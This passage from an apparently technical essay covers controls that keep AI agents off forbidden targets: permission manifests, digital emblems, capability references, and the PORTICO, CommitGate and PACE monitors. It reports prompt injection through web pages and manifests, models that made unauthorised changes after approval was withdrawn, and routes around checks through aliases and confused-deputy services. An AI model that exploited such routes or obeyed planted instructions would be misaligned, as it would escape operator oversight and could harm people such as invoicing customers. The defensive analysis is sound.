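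According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another export rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. A check of the customer's own address would miss these subsidiaries.

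### For and against banning by owner

The main argument for the 50 percent rule is that blocked persons can no longer evade sanctions by using new company names. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains that OFAC introduced it to stop them from moving their holdings into unlisted subsidiaries. If X sets up ten wholly owned companies tomorrow, the rule covers all ten immediately, even if OFAC hasn't found them. The threshold is also precise enough for software to apply.

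FinIntegrity notes that OFAC publishes no list of the companies that the rule covers, so each bank or supplier has to identify them itself. Many therefore do the same research, and some will get it wrong. According to JD Supra, a company can face civil liability even if it didn't know about the blocked owner.

Owners can also hide their interest in a property. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes transfers in which blocked persons give up property on paper but keep the benefit. In one case, a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated with a new name and new nominal owners, and carried on its business. Neither checking the reincorporated company against a list of names nor adding up the new owners' shares would reveal that it was blocked.

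Vladimir Potanin, a Russian businessman on OFAC's list, transferred ownership of a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his children. On paper, the foundations were the company's only owners. OFAC concluded that Potanin retained an interest in them and stopped their money from passing through US banks. In June 2024 the United States added the company and the foundations to the list because he controlled them.

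This is also an example of control without majority ownership, which the rule's threshold doesn't measure. OFAC has pursued such cases by another route. A blocked person's interest in property is itself frozen, whatever percentage of a company it represents. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three actions from 2025 on this basis:

| Who paid | Amount | What they had relied on |
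|---|---|---|
| GVA Capital, a venture capital firm | $215,988,868 | a legal opinion that blocked persons owned less than half |
| IPI Partners, a private equity firm | $11,485,352 | legal advice and written assurances from the investor |
| A lawyer who managed a trust | $1,092,000 | legal advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked |

Jenner & Block, a law firm, concludes that the rule now sets only the minimum checks a company should make. Another firm, Davis Polk, argues that the 2026 guidance weakens the clear distinction between ownership and control. OFAC says that the guidance only supplements the rule and doesn't have the force of law.

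In each of the three cases, OFAC found that the people involved knew of the blocked person's role, or had dealt with that person closely enough that they should have known, so the cases don't show that arithmetic is useless. GVA's penalty also covered its failure to comply with a subpoena. A company with no such knowledge would be in a different position, but it could still be liable because liability is strict.

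But OFAC's guidance changes what software would have to do. Its warning signs include a sale below market value, a transfer to a relative, a needlessly complex structure and a sale shortly before or after the owner was added to the list. None is decisive, and OFAC wants companies to consider all the circumstances together. An agent can compare dates or add up shares, but deciding whether a trust has a genuine purpose takes the kind of judgement that a semantic rule relies on. An agent that finds one of these signs should therefore pass the payment to a person.

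## Marks and registers that declare a target off limits

The rules described so far depend on an operator knowing what to protect. An agent on the open internet will come across targets its operator has never heard of, such as a small clinic's appointment server. The clinic can instead mark its own server as off limits, or an authority can enter it in a register. Before acting, the agent must look for such a declaration and, if it finds one, check that whoever made it was entitled to and work out which actions it forbids.

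Off-limits marks show that an owner refuses something, unlike proof-of-control codes, which show consent. The marks stay with the target when its name changes.

### robots.txt

The most familiar mark is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. A site's owner puts this plain text file at a fixed place on the site, such as billing.example.com/robots.txt, to list the paths that automated visitors should not fetch. A rule can apply to one crawler by name or to all of them, including agents that didn't exist when the owner wrote the file. In an early survey of 7,593 sites by Sun, Zhuang and Giles, most rules applied to all crawlers, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

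Suppose the invoicing service's file forbids every path. An agent that uses the name pay.example.com gets the same file, because the same service answers. An agent that follows the old wiki link finds that file only if it checks for one again after the redirect, since each file applies only to the host that serves it. An agent that uses the bare address 203.0.113.10 gets the file of the server's default site, which might be the manuals site.

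Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the big search engines have consistently followed it, but scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore it.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured bots' compliance by changing a site's robots.txt file. One version required a 30-second wait between pages, another left only a few pages open, and a third closed every page to most bots. AI search crawlers scored between 0.348 and 0.895, where 1 means full compliance. A slow bot can score well on the waiting rule without reading the file, so the study compared the results with the bots' behaviour under the site's ordinary file.

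*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises two earlier studies with similarly mixed results. One found moderate compliance among AI bots, and the other found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Some of the violations came from spoofing, in which a scraper uses the name of a well-known crawler. A site's log identifies visitors by a name that anyone can send, so someone reading the log may blame the wrong company. All these results are about crawlers that collect pages, and an agent doing a job for a user may behave better or worse.

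### Permission manifests

A robots.txt file can close a page to crawlers, but it can't let an agent read an invoice while forbidding it to cancel one. Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, that can. An agent looks for it at a fixed path on the site, and a single page can link to its own version, which replaces the general one.

The file has two kinds of rule. A resource rule combines an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, with a CSS selector, the pattern that web designers use to pick out parts of a page. It can also set a rate limit or require a person's approval. An action guideline is a sentence in ordinary language that begins with a term such as MUST or MUST NOT. Acme might write one of each:

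| | Resource rule | Action guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's rule | no clicking on anything that matches `.cancel-invoice` | "MUST NOT cancel an issued invoice" |
| What applies it | the browser software, before each click | the model, while it plans |
| How it can fail | a redesign renames the button, or another control does the same thing | the model misreads the sentence or loses track of it |

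The resource rule identifies its target by name, in this case the selector. It gives the same result every time, but it won't stop an agent that cancels the invoice by submitting a form or calling the site's API. The guideline covers all these routes but, like any semantic rule, depends on the model's judgement.

Marro and colleagues left out enforcement so that small sites could publish a manifest without extra infrastructure. They expect agent frameworks to check manifests by default, so that ignoring one would take a deliberate change of settings. Their library for applying the rules and their tool for writing manifests show that the scheme is practical, but they did not measure how often agents obey it. They also expect it to suit shops and booking services better than sites that rely on advertising, which lose money even when agents follow the rules.

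A hostile site could plant instructions in its manifest's guidelines, so Marro and colleagues want frameworks to treat the file as untrusted. The operator can limit the damage by letting a manifest remove permissions but never add any.

### The digital emblem

International humanitarian law protects hospitals and relief organisations in armed conflict, and a red cross, crescent or crystal on the roof makes that protection visible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants an equivalent for computers. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of the ICRC's examples. In it, malware is spreading automatically through the computers that manage an enemy's military supplies. The attackers learn that some of the infected systems carry an emblem and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to spare those systems.

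After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes how it works:

1. The hospital writes a short statement, the emblem, that lists the protected domain names or addresses and the dates between which it is valid. It normally also identifies the hospital.
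2. The hospital signs the emblem with a private cryptographic key, so that any later change to the text shows.
3. An authority, such as a government or a large aid organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which addresses the emblems cover and how long they last.
4. The hospital publishes the emblem and endorsements. Linker specifies a way to do this in the DNS, as text records.
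5. A viewer fetches them, checks the signatures and dates, and decides whether it trusts anyone who signed.

Emblems expire, which limits the harm from outdated ones. The emblem in Linker's example lasts about 31 days. No central body approves emblems, so each viewer chooses which authorities to trust. A hospital can collect endorsements from several authorities, which helps because an army may not trust the government it is fighting.

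The check returns a grade. Emblems that have no signature or fail the check get the lowest grades. Emblems with a valid signature rank higher, those whose key the organisation has publicly tied to its own web domain rank higher still, and those with an outside endorsement rank highest. Linker strongly advises viewers not to accept a bare signature from an unknown key until they have confirmed the key in some other way.

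### From a name to an address to a machine

An ADEM emblem for a domain name covers every address that the DNS links to that name, and any service running at those addresses. A viewer who knows a hospital's domain can recognise the hospital's server under its other names, because they all lead to a covered address. If the server moves, the emblem covers the new address once the hospital updates its DNS records.

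If a hospital's website shares an address with a thousand shops, a literal reading of the emblem would cover the shops too. Linker rules this out by requiring that marked assets serve only protected purposes. A clinic that rents space on a shared server would therefore have to move to its own address before it could use the emblem properly.

An agent that starts with only an address may not know which domain to look up. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Digital Emblems*, a requirements draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that a viewer who can't learn an asset's identifier can't find its emblem, and that some protected systems have no domain name. ADEM's format allows emblems to be sent directly over the network, but the IETF group's first task is limited to domain names, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*.

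A signature stops outsiders from forging an emblem, but a network administrator can still extend a genuine one to a machine it wasn't meant to cover. Liskij and colleagues describe an administrator who gives a military computer the address listed in a hospital's emblem, or routes the military computer's traffic through the hospital's computer. From outside, both machines then appear protected. Hostnames, addresses and even keys are only names, and whoever controls the network can attach them to another machine.

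Their remedy is a proof generated in a secure part of the protected device's processor and added to every encrypted connection the device opens. It shows whether the program that opened the connection is running on that same device. In their prototype this took about 144 milliseconds per connection. However, the viewer must already have a program running on the machine, so an attacker has to break in before checking. That might suit a military hacking unit, but it doesn't help an agent that should stay out unless it knows the target is permitted.

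### Checking without giving a warning

An attacker who had to announce each check for an emblem would warn the target. Fainchtein and colleagues point out that defenders could then use the emblem as an alarm, and armed forces would stop checking for it. They therefore require that nobody can detect the check. A painted cross already meets this requirement, since looking at a roof doesn't alert the people under it.

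Publishing the emblem in DNS helps conceal a check for it, because a lookup resembles ordinary traffic and can pass through a service that many people use. A hospital's own name server may still record that someone requested the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues accept some exposure if the viewer can't be singled out from a large enough group, but each design must state who could notice a check and when. The proof from Liskij and colleagues needs no special request, because the protected device adds it to every connection whether or not anyone reads it.

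Attackers are harder to hold to account when they can check for an emblem in secret. A hospital could show that its emblem was available during an attack, but not that the attacker had read it. Ordinary operators have no reason to hide their agents' checks and can log every one.

The log should include the targets that an agent spared. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that an autonomous drone might leave a target alone because of an emblem without its operators ever finding out. They then couldn't investigate whether the emblem was genuine, and misuse would be hard to detect or punish.

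### Where the emblem stands

Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that the ICRC and ETH Zurich presented a prototype on July 9, 2026, and that several national Red Cross societies have tested it. Further testing will take several years. States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by changing an annex to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

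The IETF group began work in July 2025. It must finish its requirements, then an overall architecture, and then the technical protocol. According to the IETF's list, the requirements draft was the only document the group had adopted as of July 2026, and Linker's specifications were still individual proposals. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is also involved. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, expect its role to bring formal recognition from governments.

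Attackers may not respect the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues warn that a mark may even attract attacks, and they want hospitals to be able to remove it without leaving a trace. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about marking ambulances in 1864, but that visibility turned out to protect the ambulances. The emblem is less likely to deter criminals who hold hospitals to ransom, because many already know they are attacking a hospital.

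### No-strike lists

Armed forces also keep no-strike lists, which are registers of places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The people a list protects don't have to do anything, and the attacker can consult it in secret. But the list is the attacker's own record, so it contains only what the attacker has learned.

A register entry identifies a place, usually by coordinates, but legal protection depends on how the place is used. If a school opens in a former barracks, or soldiers move into a clinic, the building's status changes while its coordinates stay correct. Two surveys of the same building may also produce slightly different coordinates, so software has to test whether areas overlap, with a margin for error, instead of looking for an exact match.

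A correct entry on a no-strike list doesn't protect a site if the attackers don't check the list. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list. The US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the list. The coordinates of their intended target led them to an open field, and they picked out the hospital because it roughly matched a description of the intended building.

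In a more recent case, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children, while Σγούρδου (2026), citing CNN in HuffPost Greece, reports 168 schoolgirls killed. The causes remain in dispute. Press accounts that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

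CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had been with a military command for months and that leaders had delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. The Pentagon had not published any findings by November 26. Old data may well have contributed to the strike, but the public evidence doesn't show how much, or whether a current no-strike entry would have prevented it.

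### What a missing mark means

A missing mark is weak evidence unless nearly every protected target has one. Let p be the share of an agent's possible targets that are protected, and m the share of protected targets that carry a mark. If nobody uses marks falsely, the probability that an unmarked target is protected is

p(1 − m)/(1 − pm).

Suppose 10% of targets are protected. If a fifth of those are marked, an unmarked target still has an 8.2% chance of being protected, only slightly below the original 10%. If 95% of them are marked, the chance falls to about 0.6%. When a marking scheme is new, almost no protected targets are marked, and some hospitals may always prefer to stay unmarked.

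The robots.txt standard lets a crawler fetch anything if the server replies that the file doesn't exist. That is a reasonable default for reading public pages, where a mistake does little harm, but a poor one for deleting data or testing a server's defences. If the server fails to respond properly, the standard requires the crawler to assume that the whole site is closed, since there may be a file it couldn't read.

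For actions that could do serious harm, a mark should only ever take permission away. The agent needs authorisation for the target first, and then checks for marks:

| Result of the check | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| a valid mark | leave the target alone and report it |
| an expired or unsigned mark, or one that fails the check | stop and ask a person |
| the lookup failed | treat the target's status as unknown and wait |
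| no mark | continue only if the operator has authorised this target |

It makes sense to ask a person in the second case because the law protects the hospital whether or not its signature is valid. Liskij and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme, where a failed proof may only mean that someone tampered with it.

An agent should demand more proof that a mark is genuine when obeying a false one would do more harm. An army that obeys a false mark may spare a real military target, so it has good reason to insist on signatures. A maintenance agent would only leave a job unfinished until somebody looked into it, so it can respect even an unsigned mark, provided it reports doing so. Without that report, anyone who could post a mark could stop the agent's work unnoticed.

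## Giving the agent a fixed reference instead of a name

Lists, judges, ownership checks and marks all depend on first working out which target a name leads to. An operator can remove this step for the agent by giving it a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies one target and carries the right to act on it. The agent uses the reference instead of a name and can't request a target for which it has no reference.

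### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a billing file. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes events of about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
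2. Staff made the compiler collect usage statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened it, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

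The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts for someone else, with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. But it could only pass the system a name, with no way to indicate which authority should apply.

Hardy considers the obvious checks on names and finds a fault in each. The compiler can't refuse all names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A ban on (SYSX)BILL would miss the other sensitive files, and programmers would have to revise it whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose which of their two authorities to use. This would have stopped the overwrite, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and not all permissions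 concerned files.

With capabilities, staff give the compiler a reference to the statistics file and to nothing else in SYSX. The user passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. A user who has no reference to the billing records can't pass one, so the compiler has nothing to check. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows a Unix version in which a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the open file's descriptor to the compiler.

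*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) identifies two conditions behind the fault. The first is ambient authority, which is permission a program uses without selecting it, much as an automatic door opens for anyone on the staff list. The second is that a target's name and the permission to use it are separate, so one party can supply the name and another the permission.

Agents often work under both conditions. The PocketOS agent, for example, combined a storage identifier with an access token it had found elsewhere. When an attacker plants instructions in a web page, the agent gets the name from the page and its permission from the operator's login.

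### How every alias fails alike

Suppose the operator gives the maintenance agent three references. A broker, which is a program outside the agent's control, keeps a table of what they mean:

| Reference | Target | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | the manuals service | read pages |
| r2 | the first web server | check status, restart |
| r3 | the second web server | check status, restart |

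The agent's tools accept a reference and an operation, and have no field for selecting a target by hostname, address or link. All five names for the invoicing service, and any new one, fail because none of the agent's references leads to it. This works only if the agent has no other route, since an agent with an ordinary command line and an open network connection could bypass the broker.

An allowlist also blocks anything not listed, but it has to interpret a name from the agent on every request. With references, the operator defines what each one stands for in the broker's table, and has to get that right. If r1 stood for the shared address, or for a hostname that the broker looked up at every use, the agent could still reach invoicing through it. An identifier that the cloud provider assigns to the manuals service itself is safer, because it stays with the service when hostnames and addresses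 change.

### Revocation, and knowing who can reach what

Miller and colleagues show that an owner can revoke a program's access later if the reference it was given is indirect. They are responding to critics who have long objected that nobody can take a capability back. They accept the critics' two reasons, which are that no other program can remove a reference once a program has it, and that the reference alone is enough to get access.

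Suppose Alice has access to a server called Carol and wants to lend that access to Bob. She creates a forwarder, F, and a switch, R. She gives F to Bob and keeps R. Bob's requests go through F and R to Carol. When Alice turns R off, R drops its reference to Carol, and F stops working for Bob and anyone he has shared it with. The extra step takes time, but two capability-based operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduce the delay by caching the result.

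A second objection is that capabilities make it hard to know who can reach what. An administrator can see everyone who may use a target by checking its conventional access list, but capabilities are references held by individual users, who may pass them on.

Miller and colleagues reply that, in the systems they defend, a program can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. If no reference connects a group of programs to the rest of the system, no access can spread into or out of the group. An administrator can therefore find the limit of an agent's reach by following references, though this takes more work than reading one list.

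Boebert argued influentially in 1984 that capability systems could not contain secrets, but Miller and colleagues reply that the argument applies only to systems that treat references as ordinary data. In Boebert's example, a program with low security clearance stores its right to write to a low-security area of memory in that same area. A program with high clearance may read the area, so it picks up the right and uses it to copy secrets there. Nearly all capability systems keep references separate from data and can stop references from crossing between security levels.

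Language models bring back Boebert's problem because everything they handle is text. A model can copy a reference into an email, and an attacker may plant instructions to make it do so. The broker therefore has to tie each reference to one agent and one task, so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

Jerry Leichter complained that the 2003 paper *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015, a mailing-list message with the same title). He is right that a bare reference is not revocable and that someone has to build the forwarder. But Miller and colleagues trace the forwarder to a 1974 thesis, so they did not invent it to answer critics. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, add that the supposed proofs against capabilities considered only how references were arranged. Such an analysis leaves out what a forwarder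 does with each request, which is how it controls access.

### References that expire with a subtask

Coding agents often keep access to a file for a whole task when they need it for only one step. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tests a monitor called PORTICO that removes this leftover access. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what else it may request, which events end each grant, and what it may never use.

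In one test, the agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to another:

1. The agent starts with references to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues references for the agent's next step.
3. The agent edits the second file through those references.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the references.
5. If the agent tries an old reference again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

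In PORTICO, the agent can't extend its access by giving a reason, because a request can only select a rule already in the contract. The agent's claim to have finished doesn't end a grant either. PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as a test it ran itself or a person's approval. It also ties each reference to one task, resource and kind of action, so a copied reference can't be used for a different one.

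Some tools still send PORTICO a file path. PORTICO reduces the path to canonical form and accepts it only if the agent has a current reference to the object at that path. Santos-Grueiro included path aliases in a set of protocol checks but did not measure how often an alias might get through.

The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small coding model. It made five attempts at each of 17 scenarios that made forbidden resources easy to reach, and at each of 37 coding tasks, many of which needed files beyond the starting set.

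| Protection | Runs with a forbidden action | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting set only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with grants | 0% | 87% |

PORTICO and the scoring program used the same contract, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. The completion rates are more informative. With only the starting set, the agent failed almost four tasks in five. With grants, it completed most of those tasks, but PORTICO's completion rate was still ten percentage points below the allowlist's.

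Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by building a version that issued the same references at the same moments but never cancelled them. That version allowed late reuse in all ten runs, while PORTICO refused it in all ten. This confirms that revocation works but doesn't show how often agents would misuse old access.

Revocation also stopped legitimate work. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model under PORTICO, and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some agents did not ask for a new one. Santos-Grueiro also classified 80 unsuccessful runs from the main experiments. In 30, PORTICO was too cautious around hostile text, in 20 the grant was too narrow, and in 15 the contract had no option for what the agent needed. The remaining 15 resulted from the model's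 inconsistency.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

A grant can be valid when an agent plans an action but withdrawn before the action takes effect. Suppose a manager approves a restart of the first web server, then cancels the approval just before the agent sends the command. The server hasn't changed, so a check that it is still the right machine will pass.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service making a change check authority in the same indivisible step as the change. The service would have to find one complete, current approval for exactly that effect.

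The paper examines 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, something changed after the approval. Several were naming failures:

| What the user approved | What the product used |
|---|---|
| a working directory | the new target of a symbolic link |
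| a command | a different program, after a change to the list of places where the system looks for programs |
| a plugin at a fixed version | the latest version on a branch with the same name |

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common such faults are across agent products.

The requirement for one complete approval matters because a service could otherwise combine parts of two. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket, and approval 4 covers version 8. Someone updates the ticket to version 8 and then revokes approval 4. A service that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), and accepts a change that nobody currently approves. If J is an approval and s a condition, the service should require

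∃J ∀s: J satisfies s,

and not merely ∀s ∃J: J satisfies s. The first formula requires one approval that meets every condition, while the second allows a different approval for each.

Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small systems: a browser, a ticket service and a group of cooperating agents. He tested each defence on 12 legitimate actions and 12 unauthorised ones. CommitGate, the paper's own monitor, selects a complete approval before passing the action on.

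| Defence | Unauthorised actions carried out | Legitimate actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Second look at the target just before acting | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Full check by the service, in the same step as the change | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same check by the service | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The second check failed every time authority was lost between that check and the change, and it also accepted forged evidence. The protection came from doing the check and the change together. CommitGate was no safer than the service's own check, but it could report which piece of evidence was missing.

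Telling the agent that its approval no longer holds also helps, though less reliably. In another experiment, an owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact during 36 runs per model. Without a notice, four of the five models completed an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 runs. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not refuse. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5 never did. Two smaller models still did so in 10 and 15 runs. In most of those 15 runs, the model had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

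All the legitimate actions in the four-way comparison went through, but other tests show that the check can block useful work. In a trial with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the service accepted all 62 writes that had a current approval and refused 69 others. Each approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so a change to a part the agent had not read could also lead to a refusal, which happened 16 times. When 16 programs tried to change the same target at once, only one succeeded, because the first change made the other approvals out of date. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

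Joining the check to the change is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the target. In that case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, it still works until it expires.

### Tracking where a value came from

An agent can use a valid reference for the wrong purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every reference it holds until one works risks becoming a confused deputy, even if each reference is legitimate. For example, an agent may properly hold a reference to an email tool but send a message to an address supplied by a web page.

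*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the origin of the values an agent uses. Just before each tool call, it freezes the call's arguments and traces them back through earlier calls to their source, such as the user, a file or a web page. It then makes two checks. The first looks for a path from an untrusted or secret value to an unsafe effect, and can block the call if it finds one. The second compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, so text on a web page can't add permissions. If the first check blocks a call that the second finds properly authorised, the tested version can still allow it.

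Li and colleagues tested PACE with three families of models on eight collections of attacks. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full test sets, the agents' task completion rate was at most three percentage points lower with PACE than without a defence.

A further test measured what each part of PACE contributed by removing parts of it. The test used 1,167 cases and the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table shows the results for AgentDojo's simulated office work and for AgentDyn, which tests agents in changing environments.

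| Protection | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Tracking of values only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Tracking alone stopped the attacks largely because it kept the agent from completing its tasks. The permission check gave almost the same protection and left the agent far more useful, so tracking where a value came from seems to add little here once the software checks what the user authorised. On the smaller set of AgentDyn tasks, full PACE also halved the number completed, but the same model lost only about three points on the full AgentDyn test. The smaller set had a different mix of tasks, so the loss may depend heavily on the type of task.

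PACE can recognise a secret in several standard encodings, but not after the model has paraphrased, translated or split it. The proof that a call cannot complete a forbidden path applies to a stricter version of PACE, which does not restore blocked calls in this way.

### What lies behind a reference

A reference is only as narrow as the service it leads to. Miller and colleagues criticise "POSIX capabilities", a set of permission flags for Unix-like systems, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. A reference to a command line on a web server could let an agent reach every file and stored password there, and a reference to a large shared host could let it reach thousands of customers. In the running example, r2 is narrow because it permits only two operations.

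A permitted service can also act on a forbidden target for the agent. Suppose a request for a manual page can include a link to a second page, which the manuals service fetches and displays with the first. The agent uses r1 correctly but puts pay.example.com in the link. The manuals service can reach invoicing, so it fetches an invoice and returns it. The manuals service is now the confused deputy, because it used its own authority to act on a name the agent supplied.

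To find such routes, an operator can extend the agent's reach in rounds. Let R₀ be the set of targets to which the agent has references, and let

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {y : some service in Rₖ will act on y at a caller's request}.

The operator repeats this until a round adds nothing. If the final set contains a prohibited target, the agent may be able to reach it indirectly. Here R₀ contains the manuals service and the two web servers, and R₁ adds invoicing. The calculation is easy, but the operator has to know everything each service will do for its callers, and the broker's table doesn't record that.

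The three 2026 designs offer limited help with this problem. PORTICO and PACE check the agent's call to a permitted tool, but not the calls that the tool makes internally. A check at the moment of effect would work only if the invoicing service required approval for the agent's request, rather than accepting the manuals service's ordinary login.

The operator can close this route by removing linked pages from what r1 permits. A more general fix is to make the manuals service use only references the caller supplies when it fetches something for that caller. The agent has no reference to invoicing, so it couldn't supply one.

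Open-ended tasks are harder to handle with fixed references. An agent with references to three web servers can restart them, but it can't search the web for the cause of an unfamiliar fault, because nobody can list the useful pages beforehand. PORTICO's requests help only if whoever wrote the contract foresaw the kind of target the agent would need. That may be realistic for routine coding, where eight contract templates covered all 70 of Santos-Grueiro's controlled tasks, though the study did not measure how long contracts take to write.

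When the agent needs something nobody foresaw, a person or program has to turn a name into a new reference, and aliases become a problem again. If a ticket mentions "the old finance archive" and the broker issues a reference to the server that is also reachable as pay.example.com, the agent will reach invoicing with a valid reference. The broker makes this decision once per target instead of once per action, which leaves time for a slower check or a person's approval, but a mistake lasts until someone revokes the reference.

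## Combining the checks and testing them against aliases

No single kind of rule catches every name for the invoicing service without also blocking something harmless. An operator can close many of the gaps by running several checks in a fixed order, so that each can use what the previous one found. When the maintenance agent proposes an action, software outside the agent would follow these steps:

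1. Put the name into canonical form, and refuse it if it has more than one valid reading.
2. Resolve the name to a target. For a hostname, this means following aliases and redirects and finding out which service answers. For an office phrase, it means consulting a directory that the operator maintains. The agent's own guess doesn't count.
3. Compare the target with the prohibited and permitted sets, and refuse if it is prohibited.
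4. Look up the target's owner and any protective marks. These can take permission away but can't grant it.
5. If the fixed rules haven't settled the matter, give a model the resolved target, the operator's written scope and the proposed action. The model can't reverse a refusal.
6. If the target is still unidentified, refuse or ask a person.
7. Act only on the target that passed the checks, using a pinned address, an open file or a fixed reference. If the binding has changed, go back to step 1.
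8. Log the name, the target and the step that decided.

For a low-risk action, such as reading a public web page, the operator may let the model in step 5 approve a target on neither list. Deleting data on such a target should require a person's approval. The log should record both the name and the target, because with names alone pay.example.com would look like any other website. With both, the operator can find new aliases by searching for every name that led to invoicing.

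The table compares this procedure with single rules. The hostname denylist contains only billing.example.com, and the allowlist contains only docs.example.com. The operator forgot to list the name in the last row, which is a second name for the manuals.

| Name the agent uses | Hostname denylist | Hostname allowlist | Address ban | Cloud account rule | Judge that sees only the name | All eight steps |
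|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing.example.com | stops | stops | stops | stops | stops | stops at step 3 |
| pay.example.com | misses | stops | stops | stops | may miss | stops at step 3 |
| 203.0.113.10 | misses | stops | stops | can't tell | can't tell | stops at step 6 |
| the redirecting link | misses, unless it checks again | stops | stops | stops, once resolved | can't tell | stops at step 3 |
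| "the invoice server" | usually misses | stops | stops | stops, once resolved | stops | stops at step 3, if the directory lists it |
| docs.example.com | allows | allows | **wrongly stops** | allows | allows | allows |
| help.example.com | allows | **wrongly stops** | **wrongly stops** | allows | allows | allows |

The bare address reaches step 6 because it leads to a server that handles both invoicing and the manuals. The refusal should include an instruction to use a hostname instead. The other results depend on step 2. For example, if pay.example.com has its own address record, the resolver has to read the shared server's routing table to connect that hostname with invoicing.

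None of these cases depends on the model's output. The model would be useful for an unlisted server such as reports.example.com, which might store invoices. Even with this procedure, the agent can still get an invoice if the manuals service fetches one for it.

### What the judge needs to know

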